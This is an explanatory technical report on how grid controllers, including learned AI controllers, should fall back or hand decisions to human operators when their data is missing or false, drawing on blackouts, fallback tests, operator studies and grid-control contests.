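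People disagree about how much this delayed recovery. Velar (2025), a manager at the national coordinator, writes in *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025* that one large transmission company's outage lasted three hours and slowed restoration. He adds that several regional restoration centres could no longer monitor or control the equipment they needed, and that some plants intended to restart the grid failed to synchronise with it. Transelec denies causing a delay. It had staff in substations who could operate equipment on site, mobile and satellite telephones worked, and full restoration came hours after its SCADA returned.

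La Tercera's *Apagón 25F* reports that Chile's regulator brought charges against the coordinator and eight companies, so both sides had reasons to defend themselves. Transelec shows that recovery could begin without SCADA, but not that it was as fast as it would have been with it. Losing remote control at several centres very probably slowed the recovery somewhat. Nobody has shown by how much, because the plants that failed to restart also slowed it. Customers on regulated tariffs had 90% of their demand restored after nine hours, and everyone had power within 24 hours.

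The causes of the SCADA failure are clearer. An audit by the consultancy Quanta Technology, quoted by La Tercera, concluded that the required tests would have revealed the weaknesses in the building's power supply. The regulator also fined two other companies, CGE Transmisión and Engie, for failing to maintain backup installations for SCADA, according to the Chilean outlet TVR. A fallback that depends on batteries needs to be tested by switching off the main supply.

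### Default settings in field equipment

Small solar systems and wind farms usually have no operator to take over when communication fails, so engineers give them a default setting. SA Power Networks, the network company in South Australia, offers homes a flexible export limit. The limit is as much as 10 kilowatts per phase when the local wires have spare capacity and as little as 1.5 when they do not. An inverter that loses contact with the company falls back to the 1.5-kilowatt limit. The limit applies only to exports, so the household can still use its own solar power.

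In Britain, network companies use active network management to connect more generators than the local lines could carry at full output. A central controller reduces some generators' output when a line approaches its limit. If a generator loses contact with that controller, its local unit reduces output to a level agreed beforehand, which may be zero.

| System | Trigger | Waiting time | Default action | Way back |
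|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Australian solar home | No valid limit from the network company | Until the limits already received expire | Export no more than 1.5 kW per phase | A new limit arrives |
| British managed generator | Lost contact with the central controller | A time-out set for each scheme | Reduce to the agreed level | Contact returns and the controller sends a new limit |
| AEMO's market software | SCADA values stop arriving | None; it acts at the next five-minute run | Reuse old values and targets | Valid readings arrive |
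| Australian generators in 2021 | A request from AEMO | The time it takes to contact them | Follow targets by hand and respond to local frequency | AEMO asks them to reconnect |
| Chilean line relay | Failed communications module | None described | Stop comparing currents; the second set continues | Resynchronise the link, which tripped the line |

The solar and wind defaults are designed to protect local wires from too much power. They do this well because lowering output can't overload a wire that was carrying more a moment earlier. A shortage of generation on the wider grid calls for higher output instead. An inverter without a link cannot distinguish between the two problems with certainty, though a falling frequency at its own terminals would suggest a shortage.

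All of these triggers also depend on the equipment detecting that something has stopped. If a server fails but keeps repeating its last message with a new time stamp, the inverter will treat the old limit as current and never use its default.

### When thousands of devices fall back together

Suppose that 100,000 South Australian homes, each with a single-phase connection, are exporting 5 kilowatts on a sunny afternoon. If one home's internet connection fails, the grid loses 3.5 kilowatts and nobody notices. If the network company's server fails, every inverter eventually runs out of valid limits:

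100,000 × (5 − 1.5) kilowatts = 350 megawatts

The inverter cannot tell these two failures apart, because both look like silence.

While South Australia is connected to its neighbours, they can make up the loss if the interconnectors have room. Suppose instead that the state is on its own, with 3,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy as in 2016, and that every inverter cuts its exports at the same instant. The formula for the rate of change of frequency gives

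(350 × 50) / (2 × 3,000) = 2.9 hertz per second

That is just below the 3 hertz per second that load shedding could handle with high confidence in AEMO's simulations. The frequency would fall this fast even though no line or plant had failed.

Spreading the response over time largely removes the problem. If each inverter waits for a random time of up to ten minutes before changing its output, the grid loses about 35 megawatts a minute, which other plants can replace if they have the reserves. Some local wires may then stay overloaded for up to ten minutes, which they can usually tolerate. High voltage may need correcting sooner, so each inverter should still respond immediately to voltage at its own terminals. The increase when control returns should also be spread out, because if the server restarts and sends every home a limit of 5 kilowatts at once, the grid suddenly gains 350 megawatts.

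In 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data centres in the United States disconnected at once after a fault on a transmission line, an event covered in Energy-Storage.news' *NERC report says BESS in ERCOT can improve primary frequency response*. NERC's review found that some of the data centres' backup power systems counted voltage dips and disconnected from the grid after three within a minute. Staff had to reconnect the data centres by hand. South Australia's wind turbines had used similar counters in 2016.

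Shared software creates the same exposure without any physical fault. On 19 August 2025, a fault at a company that supplies output forecasts to generators caused a spike in Australia's grid frequency, according to WattClarity. Generators' own forecasts had been among the few inputs unaffected by AEMO's 2021 failure. They did not depend on AEMO's SCADA, but forecasts from the same supplier can fail together. Similarly, if many sites ran the same learned control model, one unfamiliar pattern of missing data could send them all into fallback at once.

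### Government rules on AI in grid control

NERC's standards for control rooms do not distinguish between learned and conventional software. A company that adds a learned controller still has to assess its grid every 30 minutes and know when its alarms have failed. The standards do not require the controller to pass a test with missing data.

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, including power grids. Under these voluntary principles, companies should keep people responsible for safety, oversee what the AI does, and design it so that it can fail without interrupting critical operations. The agencies also advise against letting language models make safety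 decisions. The guidance covers many industries, and a grid company would still have to choose its own waiting times and default actions.

The EU's binding AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Article 14 requires that people be able to override such a system or bring it to a halt in a safe state. Article 15 requires resilience to errors and faults, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for the Act's listed high-risk uses, which include electricity supply, to December 2027, and the other high-risk duties to August 2028.

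The Act does not explain what a safe halt means for a grid controller, given that stopping the controller may itself cause harm. The company would need a second controller or a tested default to take over when somebody presses the stop button.

The Act may also not cover all grid controllers. Its preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. Software that detects an overheating transformer fits that description. A learned load-frequency controller may not, because the grid needs load-frequency control to operate normally. A company could therefore argue that the high-risk duties do not apply to the controller, even though its failure would matter more than the failure of the overheating detector.

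## When handing control to an operator helps

When a controller cannot trust its measurements, handing the decision to an operator helps only if the benefit of the operator's better judgement outweighs the harm that occurs while the controller waits. Many rules treat a handover as the safe fallback, even though it takes time and the operator may be looking at the same bad data.

### Comparing the expected losses

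An expected loss is the harm from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. A controller should hand over if

L(controller) > L(operator) + W

L(controller) is the expected loss if the controller decides now, and L(operator) is the expected loss from the operator's decision. W is the expected harm from the delay, which covers the time the operator needs to notice the problem, understand it and choose a remedy, plus any extra time that remedy takes to work.

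Suppose that a controller reads a line as overloaded and could disconnect customers to protect it, but two sensors disagree. A wrong decision either way would make customers lose 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. The controller has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the operator a 5% chance. The operator needs ten minutes, and each minute of waiting adds an average loss of 10 megawatt-hours because the line might fail in the meantime. The expected loss is 0.20 × 1,000 = 200 megawatt-hours if the controller decides, and 10 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 150 if it hands over. The controller should therefore hand over, but small changes in these numbers can reverse that conclusion.

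| Situation | Loss if the controller decides now | Loss if it hands over | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 200 | 150 | Hand over |
| The operator needs 20 minutes | 200 | 250 | Decide now |
| The operator has only the same doubtful readings and is wrong 20% of the time | 200 | 300 | Decide now |
| The same operator spends two more minutes telephoning the substation, and is then wrong 5% of the time | 200 | 170 | Hand over |
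| The operator misses one handover in ten, and a missed handover costs 1,000 | 200 | 245 | Decide now |
| The operator misses one in ten, but the controller decides by itself after ten minutes of silence | 200 | 165 | Hand over |

In the original example, the operator's better judgement is worth 150 megawatt-hours, so the controller can wait up to 15 minutes for the operator. On a grid with little inertia, where each second of delay might lose 100 megawatt-hours, it could wait only 1.5 seconds.

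If every wrong decision costs the same amount, D, the rule becomes a threshold on the controller's chance of error:

chance the controller is wrong > chance the operator is wrong + W/D

In the example, the threshold is 5% + 10% = 15%. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains that Chow's rule, a classic rule for when a program should refuse to classify an uncertain case, is the special case in which whoever takes over is never wrong. That rule would set the threshold at 10%, so a controller with a 12% chance of error would hand over, even though doing so would raise the expected loss from 120 to 150.

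Research on "learning to defer" does not assume that the expert is always right. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) trains a program on a loss that counts the program's errors when it answers and the expert's errors when it defers. This requires records of how well the expert decides. Grid emergencies are rare, so there would be the fewest records for the decisions that matter most.

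*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) adds a fee for each consultation, so asking an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. For a grid controller, the fee is mostly the harm from waiting, which grows as the operator takes longer to decide. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) shows that an expert who is a poor choice without advice can become the best choice with it, if the advice improves the decision enough to justify obtaining it. In the table, calling the substation has this effect.

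These rules depend on how accurately the controller estimates its own chance of error. In 2019, TenneT's controller had frozen readings that looked normal, so a handover rule based on its confidence would probably not have triggered during the 44 hours. A separate check on the data must also be able to trigger a handover.

Missed emergencies and false alarms also cause different losses. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* proposes choosing between a person and a machine based on those losses, each one's error rates, and how often failures occur. Suppose that a missed emergency loses 1,000 megawatt-hours and a false alarm loses 20. The controller misses 1% of emergencies and raises a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases, while the operator misses 15% and raises a false alarm in 1%. If one case in 100 is a real emergency, the operator does better, losing an average of 1.7 megawatt-hours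 per case compared with the controller's 2.1. But if three in 100 are real, as might happen in a storm, the controller's average loss is 2.2 and the operator's is 4.7.

### Time, information and awareness in the three blackouts

The formula suggests three practical tests. There must be enough time, the operator must have information that the controller lacks, and the operator must know that a handover has happened. The table applies these tests to the three blackouts, as if a controller had been in charge and considered handing over.

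| | Ohio, 2003 | Spain, 2025 | South Australia, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the count | Harding-Chamberlin line trips, 15:05 | Voltage starts its steady rise, 12:32:00 | Last wind farms drop to zero, 16:18:15.1 |
| End of the count | Sammis-Star line trips, 16:06 | Plants near Badajoz trip, 12:33:16 | Heywood interconnector trips, 16:18:15.8 |
| Time available | About 61 minutes | 76 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
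| Operator's information | Worse than SCADA's, apart from telephone calls | Knew the morning's problems, but could not see rooftop solar | Did not know the ride-through limits |
| Awareness of the need to act | Not until about 15:45 | Knew voltage control was weak, but not how little time was left | None possible in the time |
| What the rule favours | Hand over, but only with the controller's evidence | Switch reactors automatically; let people arrange reserves earlier | Act automatically, within limits people set beforehand |

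The main obstacle to a decision in Ohio was a lack of information rather than a lack of time. The operators' alarms had failed, so they knew less about the grid than SCADA could have shown them. If a controller reading SCADA directly had handed over to them, it would have needed to show them which breakers had opened and which line would overload next, because they thought nothing was wrong. The operators did have one advantage over a controller, because they received AEP's telephone calls and it would not have.

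PNNL, a US national laboratory, examined operators' transcripts and the 2003 investigation and found that operators often had information they did not use. They telephoned neighbouring control rooms for predictable facts that existing displays could have shown them. PNNL called poor information sharing a chronic problem.

Spain's blackout shows why the delay has to include the time a remedy takes to work. *The Iberian blackout* (Ferrandon-Cervantes and Alvarez-Bustos, 2025) reports that at about 12:26 Red Eléctrica ordered more conventional generation in the south to start. It expected the generation within an hour and a half, but the blackout came seven minutes after the order. The remedy was sensible but far too slow. In the last 76 seconds, a person might have approved one prepared action, but probably could not have worked out which of many reactors to connect.

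In South Australia, the time available for a handover depends on when the count starts. Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms*, give 90 seconds, counted from the first line fault. For most of that time, AEMO's models gave no reason to expect the wind farms to stop, so neither a controller nor an operator would have known there was a decision to make.

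### Why taking over is difficult

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why people struggle to take over from machines. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who then gets less practice and loses skill. The operator usually has to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

The operator also needs time to build a mental picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to act before then does so on minimal information. Watching continuously does not solve this. She cited studies showing that even motivated people lose effective attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens.

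A controller can make this worse by hiding the problem. If it keeps correcting a slow drift, the operator sees nothing unusual until the controller can no longer correct it. Bainbridge therefore argued that "automatic systems should fail obviously", and that they should also monitor for unusual changes in what they control. A voltage controller, for example, could warn the operator when it has used most of its reactors, even though the voltage is still normal.

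Her paper draws on research in process plants and aviation and includes no measurements of grid operators. Later work on "levels of automation" tested related ideas by dividing a task into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 people share a simulated task with automation in different ways and made the automation fail several times. While the automation worked, it helped most when it carried out the chosen action, but people recovered less well from failures if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves.

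Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for it among licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale control room simulator and did not find the expected pattern. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not properly tested what happens when automation fails. Licensed crews resemble grid operators more than most laboratory subjects do, so the size of the effect in a real control room remains uncertain.

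### Experiments with operators and their equivalents

The display affects how quickly people find a problem. In *Human Factors Aspects of Power System Voltage Contour Visualizations* (2003), Overbye, Wiegmann and colleagues gave 43 power-engineering students a simulated 118-node grid. In each of 26 scored trials, a line or generator failed and one to 13 voltages fell too low. The students had to find the lowest voltage and then correct the problem by switching capacitors.

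Students who saw coloured areas instead of numbers were more than twice as fast at finding the lowest voltage when many voltages were low, and made fewer wrong choices. But students who saw only numbers fixed the low voltages faster and used fewer capacitors, partly because the colours covered the capacitor symbols. A handover screen that helps an operator notice a problem may therefore make it harder to solve.

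Trained operators can act quickly when the problem and the remedy are clear. Overbye and colleagues describe an event on 6 July 1999 on the Delmarva Peninsula, on the US east coast. The loss of an 85-megawatt generator set off about 85 low-voltage alarms within two minutes. Operators immediately disconnected customers, which may have prevented a voltage collapse. This is a single success, but it shows that people can sometimes act fast enough in an event lasting minutes.

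Software advice does not necessarily make people faster. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a neural network that recommended ways to prevent overloads and other violations. The only participant, an engineer who had worked for several utilities, solved scenarios with and without the advice in trials of roughly ten minutes. He was slightly slower with it, though the difference was not statistically significant, and he often ignored it. The software identified equipment by number, while operators use substation names, and some recommendations conflicted with normal practice.

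*To Err is Human* (Burnham, 2016) reports early observations of operators from Green Mountain Power, a Vermont utility, who restored power in five simulated outages with and without automation. The most expert operator was the slowest. Operators tended to rush and to make decisions on screen before talking to the field crew. The simulation may have encouraged this, but the behavior is still a reason not to judge a handover only by speed.

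The closest test of how people handle false readings comes from nuclear power. In *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019) put two operators in a simulator for three days. The displays correctly showed a leak of cooling water in two scenarios and falsely showed normal conditions in four. The reactor core always had enough cooling, and the operators noticed that some indicators didn't fit. But automatic safety systems also acted, so the result does not show that people alone could have coped.

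The two operators said they normally follow written procedures to make the plant safe first and diagnose the problem later. This works well for a reactor that can shut down. A grid operator with doubtful readings has no equivalent procedure that is safe in every case, and may have trouble finding the right procedure for the situation. Afzal and colleagues studied Australian operators, who each worked with seven screens, and found that their mental load rose during unexpected events. The operators had to find the procedures they needed among hundreds of Word documents while telling colleagues aloud what they were doing.

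Time pressure also limits how far operators can question the data. Dispatchers interviewed for *Cybersecurity Awareness in the Power Grid* said they had no time during their first response to check whether an incident might be a cyber-attack. Ambulance dispatchers in *Between compliance and complexity* used automatic recommendations less when an emergency was complex. If grid operators behave the same way, they will use a controller's advice less in the complex cases that most often lead to a handover.

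None of these experiments measured how long a grid operator takes to take over from a controller that has bad data, or how often the operator then decides correctly. The formula needs both numbers. Utilities could measure them in their training simulators.

### AI assistants in control rooms

RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, has worked on a controller that alerts operators early when it may need help. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) argued in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* that operators already had too many applications and too much information to supervise the grid in the traditional way. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) describe a later proposal from Marot's group for software that sends an alarm in advance when it has low confidence in its next actions. This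 gives the operator time to understand the situation before having to decide. Simulator contests have since scored agents on such warnings.

RTE and TenneT researchers also take part in AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for electricity, railways and air traffic. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project covers full human control, people and AI learning together, and full AI control. By September 2025 it had defined 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios, along with simulated failures and protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust. These are plans and tools for testing, not results from operators. The project's assistant, AINETUS, includes an alarm function, according to AI4REALNET (2026). Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* says AINETUS will also include software for estimating uncertainty.

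TenneT has put a tool called GridOptions in a control room. It suggests several ways to relieve overloaded lines over the next 24 hours and gives evidence for and against each, but the operator makes every decision. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues tested it with all eight senior operators who used it (*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, 2025). All eight finished the 11 small tasks they were given. Four needed no help, two asked a question near the end, and two asked for help more often. The average score was 90 out of 100 for task success and 69 for trust.

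This is good evidence that operators can use the tool but weak evidence about handovers, because the test did not include poor recommendations or stressful situations. An operator planning for tomorrow has time to reject bad advice, and the researchers suggest testing whether operators would notice it.

### Fast automation or human approval

Some engineers want automation to act alone during an emergency, within limits that people set beforehand. Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, however expensive. She added that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. In Dehghani and colleagues' inverter design, an operator sets the limit by choosing how much capacity to keep in reserve, and a fast controller acts within it.

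These engineers also have reason to doubt the value of approval. Bainbridge pointed out that a person cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer replaced them because it decides faster and weighs more factors. An operator who approves every request within five seconds delays the action and contributes very little judgement.

Others hold that a person must approve any action with serious consequences. A controller can use only its designers' model and its sensors' readings, while an operator may have heard about a bushfire or a repair crew. Disconnecting customers is also a choice about who suffers, and the public can reasonably expect a person to be accountable for it. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* treats human oversight, traceable actions and role-based access as requirements for AI agents that work for transmission operators.

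The two sides mostly agree that an operator shouldn't have to approve a relay trip, and that software shouldn't decide alone to black out a city when there are hours to discuss it. They disagree more about cases like Ohio, where the remedy was drastic but there was up to an hour to decide. Requiring approval is reasonable in such cases if the request comes with evidence and a deadline, but it is harder to decide what the controller should do if nobody answers.

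### Authority granted in advance

People can also approve some actions before an emergency. For load shedding, engineers already choose the settings beforehand, and nobody approves each disconnection. A grid company could give a controller similar authority over a short list of actions. The limits below are illustrative.

| Action | What the controller may do alone | If its data are in doubt |
|---|---|---|
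| Connect a shunt reactor when voltage is high | Connect up to three in ten minutes | Continue only where two local sensors agree |
| Discharge a battery when frequency falls | Full power for up to ten minutes | Use the frequency at the battery's terminals |
| Disconnect customers | Up to 200 megawatts, then ask | Require two independent signs of danger |
| Disconnect a large part of a city | Prepare the action and ask the operator | Ask, and show which readings are in doubt |

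The expected-loss formula can be used to decide what belongs on the list. An action is a good candidate if waiting would do a lot of harm, a mistake is easy to undo and the operator is unlikely to have information that the controller lacks. Connecting a reactor for a few minutes usually meets all three conditions, but reconnecting a damaged transmission line usually fails the third, because the operator may know that a tree is lying on it.

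The list can also specify what happens when an operator doesn't respond. In the example of the overloaded line, letting the controller decide after ten minutes of silence reduced the expected loss from 245 to 165 megawatt-hours. This worked because the controller's decision was fairly good. If poor readings made it wrong 90% of the time, the expected loss would be 235 megawatt-hours, and a fallback that doesn't use those readings, such as a relay with its own sensor, would be better.

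Giving operators authority in advance would also help them. With a written list, they would know which actions they can take without asking a manager or risking blame.

A list of permitted emergency actions can only cover emergencies that someone has imagined. A list written in Spain before the blackout would probably have included reconnecting lines to stop an oscillation, but doing so raised the voltage. Several permitted actions can also be dangerous together. Staff in Spain disconnected 17 reactors within ten minutes, so a limit on each reactor would not be enough without a limit on the total. And if the conditions for acting depend on telemetry, a frozen measurement can let the controller act when it should not, or prevent it from acting when it needs to.

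Operators get less practice as automation handles more situations. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impractical, giving them time on a simulator. She thought the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training, because operators would rarely have to intervene. EPRI notes that Europe has no common requirement for grid operators to train on simulators or hold a standard certificate.

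## Experiments on controllers with missing or false data

Engineers can repeat the same disturbance with good data and with bad data to learn in advance whether a controller's limits and fallback will work when its data fails. Britain's grid operator sponsored a thorough set of these tests on a conventional controller, and they revealed a fallback that did not start.

### Britain's fast frequency scheme

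Between 2015 and 2019 the operator developed Enhanced Frequency Control Capability (EFCC) for a grid that was losing inertia. The scheme was meant to detect a sudden change in frequency, calculate how much power the grid needed and start supplying it within half a second, according to National Grid ESO's *The Enhanced Frequency Control Capability (EFCC) project closing down report* (2019). GE built the controllers.

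PMUs send their readings to a regional computer, which combines them into one set of values for its region. Every 20 milliseconds it sends these to local controllers at batteries, power plants and other sites. Each local controller combines the regions to estimate the frequency of the whole grid, then decides how much power to release. It also calculates how much of the data it can use:

confidence = weight of the regions with good data / weight of all regions

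The tests used three regions with equal weights, so confidence fell to 67% when one region's data went missing and to 33% when two did. Below 50%, the local controller was supposed to fall back to its own PMU. In this local mode it releases 20% of its power each time frequency passes one of five preset levels.

Engineers at the University of Strathclyde tested the real controllers against a simulated British grid, which drove a large motor-generator supplying a physical 11,000-volt network (Hong, 2018, *Testing of the Enhanced Frequency Control Capability (EFCC) Scheme*). In the standard disturbance, the simulated grid lost 1,000 megawatts while it had 82,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy. With good communications, the scheme kept frequency above 49.5 hertz whenever it had power available in the region of the loss, and it correctly ignored every short circuit.

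### A fallback that did not start

The fallback failed its first test. When engineers disconnected the links to the regional computers, the local controller stayed in wide-area mode, where it could not detect a disturbance or release power. Hong records that GE confirmed an internal fault on 19 June 2017 and sent a corrected version on 7 July.

The engineers found two more defects in local mode. The controller detected disturbances but ordered no power, and it sometimes misidentified a short circuit as high frequency and ordered a response in the wrong direction. GE also corrected these defects. In a later test, the engineers delayed the messages from all three regions by 300 milliseconds, which was 100 milliseconds longer than the controller was set to wait. The controller switched to local mode and released all its power in five steps, as intended.

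GE had designed this fallback, but it did not work. A test with working communications could not have revealed the first defect, because it would not have triggered the controller to switch.

### Losing one region's data, then two

In another set of tests, Hong delayed the data sent to one local controller so that it arrived too late to use. A second controller had good communication links throughout. Each test included the loss of 1,000 megawatts and, separately, a short circuit that required no response.

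| Data missing at the first controller | Detecting the lost generation | Response to the loss | Response to the short circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.2 seconds after the loss | Frequency falls to 49.59 Hz | None, correctly |
| Region 1, where the generation was lost | 0.04 seconds earlier | Slower and smaller | None, correctly |
| Region 2 | 0.02 seconds later | Slower and smaller | None, correctly |
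| Region 3 | No measurable change | Slower and smaller | Releases power by mistake |
| Regions 2 and 3 | 0.26 seconds later | Local mode; frequency falls to 49.48 Hz | None, correctly |

Without the scheme, frequency fell to about 49.30 hertz. The fallback therefore kept more than half of the benefit, although the second controller, which still had all its data, contributed.

The false response is the more important result. When data from two regions was missing, the controller fell back to its own PMU and did not respond to the short circuit. When only region 3's data was missing, its confidence was 67%, so it stayed in wide-area mode and falsely responded to the short circuit.

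The short circuit had disturbed Region 3 least. Suppose a short circuit makes frequency appear to change at 0.3 hertz per second in two regions and not at all in the third. The average is 0.2 hertz per second across all three regions, but 0.3 without the third. A controller set to act at 0.25 would then respond only if the third region's data was missing. The EFCC controllers also had a block that stopped them from acting during a short circuit, but in this test the apparent rate of change was still too high when the block ended.

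The confidence level reflected how many regions were missing but not how much the missing one mattered. In separate tests reported by NESO (2018), the body that now operates Britain's grid, the same disturbance looked different depending on how close the PMUs were. The conclusion was that the choice of PMU sites and weights needed more work before anyone used the scheme. A controller could also calculate what reading from the missing region would change its decision, and wait or fall back if that reading is plausible.

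### Random losses and losses with a shared cause

Hong also dropped messages at random. With 60% missing, the controller responded almost normally in one run, but late and with less power in a repeat of the test. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a controller can cope with missing data.

To set a limit, Hong calculated the chance that data from at least two of the three regions would keep arriving for half a second, which is 25 messages in a row. If each message goes missing with probability p, the chance for a single moment is

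(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)²

At a loss rate of 3.8% this is 99.58%, and 99.58% raised to the 25th power is about 90%. Hong therefore recommended keeping losses below 3.8% for 90% confidence. This limit is cautious because the controller fills short gaps by interpolation and may decide in less than half a second.

But the calculation also assumes that the three links fail independently. If all three messages were always lost together, the chance for a single moment would be 1 − p, and losses would have to stay below about 0.4% for the same confidence, a limit nine times stricter. The incidents in Florida and Chile suggest that a shared cable or power supply could cause such failures.

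The engineers had only one device for degrading communications, so they never disturbed the links from the PMUs and the links to the local controllers at the same time. When they corrupted individual bits, the controller detected the damaged messages and discarded them. The communication tests therefore covered missing and late data thoroughly, but they did not include a frozen measurement or any other wrong value that looked valid.

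### The follow-up trial of 2024

National Grid ESO never launched the frequency service it had planned around EFCC, because its needs had changed and it developed other fast services instead. Its successor, NESO, returned to the idea with new control software in a trial that ended in 2024. According to *Trial on Implementation of Wide Area Monitoring and Control System (WAMCS)* (2024), the engineers fed the system synthetic PMU data and sent its commands to devices in two offices, so no real power changed.

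This version had a stricter rule for missing data. It did nothing if fewer than 80% of PMUs were available, and the tests confirmed this. The trial had eight PMUs, so if all eight count equally, losing two is enough to stop the system from responding. This prevents a false response, but if a generator fails at that moment, the grid gets no help from the system unless equipment at each site can respond by itself. NESO notes that users can change the threshold and would typically lower it as they add PMUs.

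Across 29 cases, the system worked as expected except when RoCoF was close to the level at which it was set to act. By the usual formula, a loss of 1,000 megawatts with 82,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy makes frequency fall at

(1,000 × 50) / (2 × 82,000) = 0.305 hertz per second

One of the settings was 0.3, so a serious loss could fall within the range where the system sometimes failed to respond. However, a second rule made it act once frequency reached 49.2 hertz.

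A command typically took 420 milliseconds to reach a site. The engineers measured the delay in two parts and added them, because security rules kept the trial system separate from the live PMU data. At 0.305 hertz per second, frequency falls by 0.13 hertz in that time. At the 6 hertz per second seen in South Australia in 2016, it would fall by 2.5 hertz, so the scheme would be too slow for a grid like that even with perfect data. NESO is keeping the scheme as a future option in case Britain's existing fast frequency services prove insufficient.

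### Contests for learned controllers

France's RTE created a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which researchers train software agents to operate a simulated grid. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that the first contest, in 2019, used a grid with only 14 nodes, and that an agent scored zero if its grid failed. The contests run on Grid2Op, an open-source simulator developed for them.

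*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules of the 2021 contest, which asked agents to warn an operator before failing. The grid was about a third of a standard 118-node test network, and each of the 24 scenarios covered a week in five-minute steps. At every step the agent received the complete state of the grid, including the flow on each line. It could reconnect lines, rearrange connections inside a substation or change the output of power plants. The simulator then calculated the new flows.

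A line that stayed overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes, disconnected automatically, and its load shifted to other lines. A program called the opponent also disconnected one line about once a day, for two to eight hours. The agent failed the scenario if any customers lost power.

Agents could send a warning that named one of three regions. The organisers gave the imaginary operator a limited attention budget to stop agents from warning constantly. Each warning used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three.

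A warning counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, and 35 minutes was ideal. The published formula is

score = 100 × (1 − |35 − minutes of warning| / 25) × region factor

The region factor was 1 if the agent named the right region and 0.67 if it did not. A failure without a valid warning scored −200, and a scenario without a failure scored 100. This warning score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

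The published results fit a more lenient formula, in which the fraction is squared. A warning 45 minutes ahead that named the wrong region would score 40 under the printed formula, but it scores 56 in the published results.

### How well the winners predicted their own failures

The contest attracted 100 participants. The results of the two best agents follow. The region counts come from comparing each score with the timing of its warning.

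| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid warning | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Valid warnings that named the right region | 1 | 0 |
| Failures where the best warning came too late | 3 | 3 |
| Failures where the best warning came too early | 0 | 1 |
| Warnings per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for a warning | 1.5% | 10% |

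The winner predicted 63% of its eight failures, but with so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. The late warnings often came when the opponent had removed an important line and the grid failed within minutes.

Most warnings did not come before a failure. The winner sent roughly 80 warnings, or 0.63 a day over about 132 simulated days. Some may have been about real dangers that the winner then averted, and the contest's only penalty for a false alarm was a deduction from the budget. A real operator who received 80 warnings and saw five failures might start to ignore the warnings.

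Marot and colleagues conclude that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet. They point out that in some scenarios the agents seemed to time their last warning well only because they had run out of budget, and would otherwise have sent another.

Marot and colleagues also tested simple warning rules on two other controllers, one that did nothing and one that searched for good actions. All the scenarios ended in failure. A rule that warned when one line was out and another was overloaded gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios for the passive controller and 10 of 24 for the active one. Adding a check for what would happen if another line failed raised the totals to 21 and 13. The active controller's failures were harder to predict because the rule could not identify in advance which overloads the controller would fix. A warning system may therefore need retesting whenever the controller it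 monitors improves.

These results show how well an agent can detect the limits of its plan when its data is complete and correct. The winner sent a warning when it found an overload that no sequence of its actions could relieve. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, describes another design with a similar trigger. If the reading for the overloaded line froze at a safe value, an agent of this kind would not detect the overload and probably would not send a warning.

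### A learned controller with a safety layer

A more recent design checks a learned controller's proposals before they take effect. In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026), the controller takes over load-frequency control on a 140-node model of the north-eastern North American grid. It uses the same type of neural network as a language model, but learned from 12 simulated hours of a conventional controller's work instead of text. Every tenth of a second, it processes about 700 readings and proposes new outputs for 48 generators.

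The safety layer first predicts whether the proposal would overload a line, then uses a simplified model of the whole grid to predict frequency over the next second. If either check fails, a conventional controller sets the outputs instead, which makes this a form of the Simplex design.

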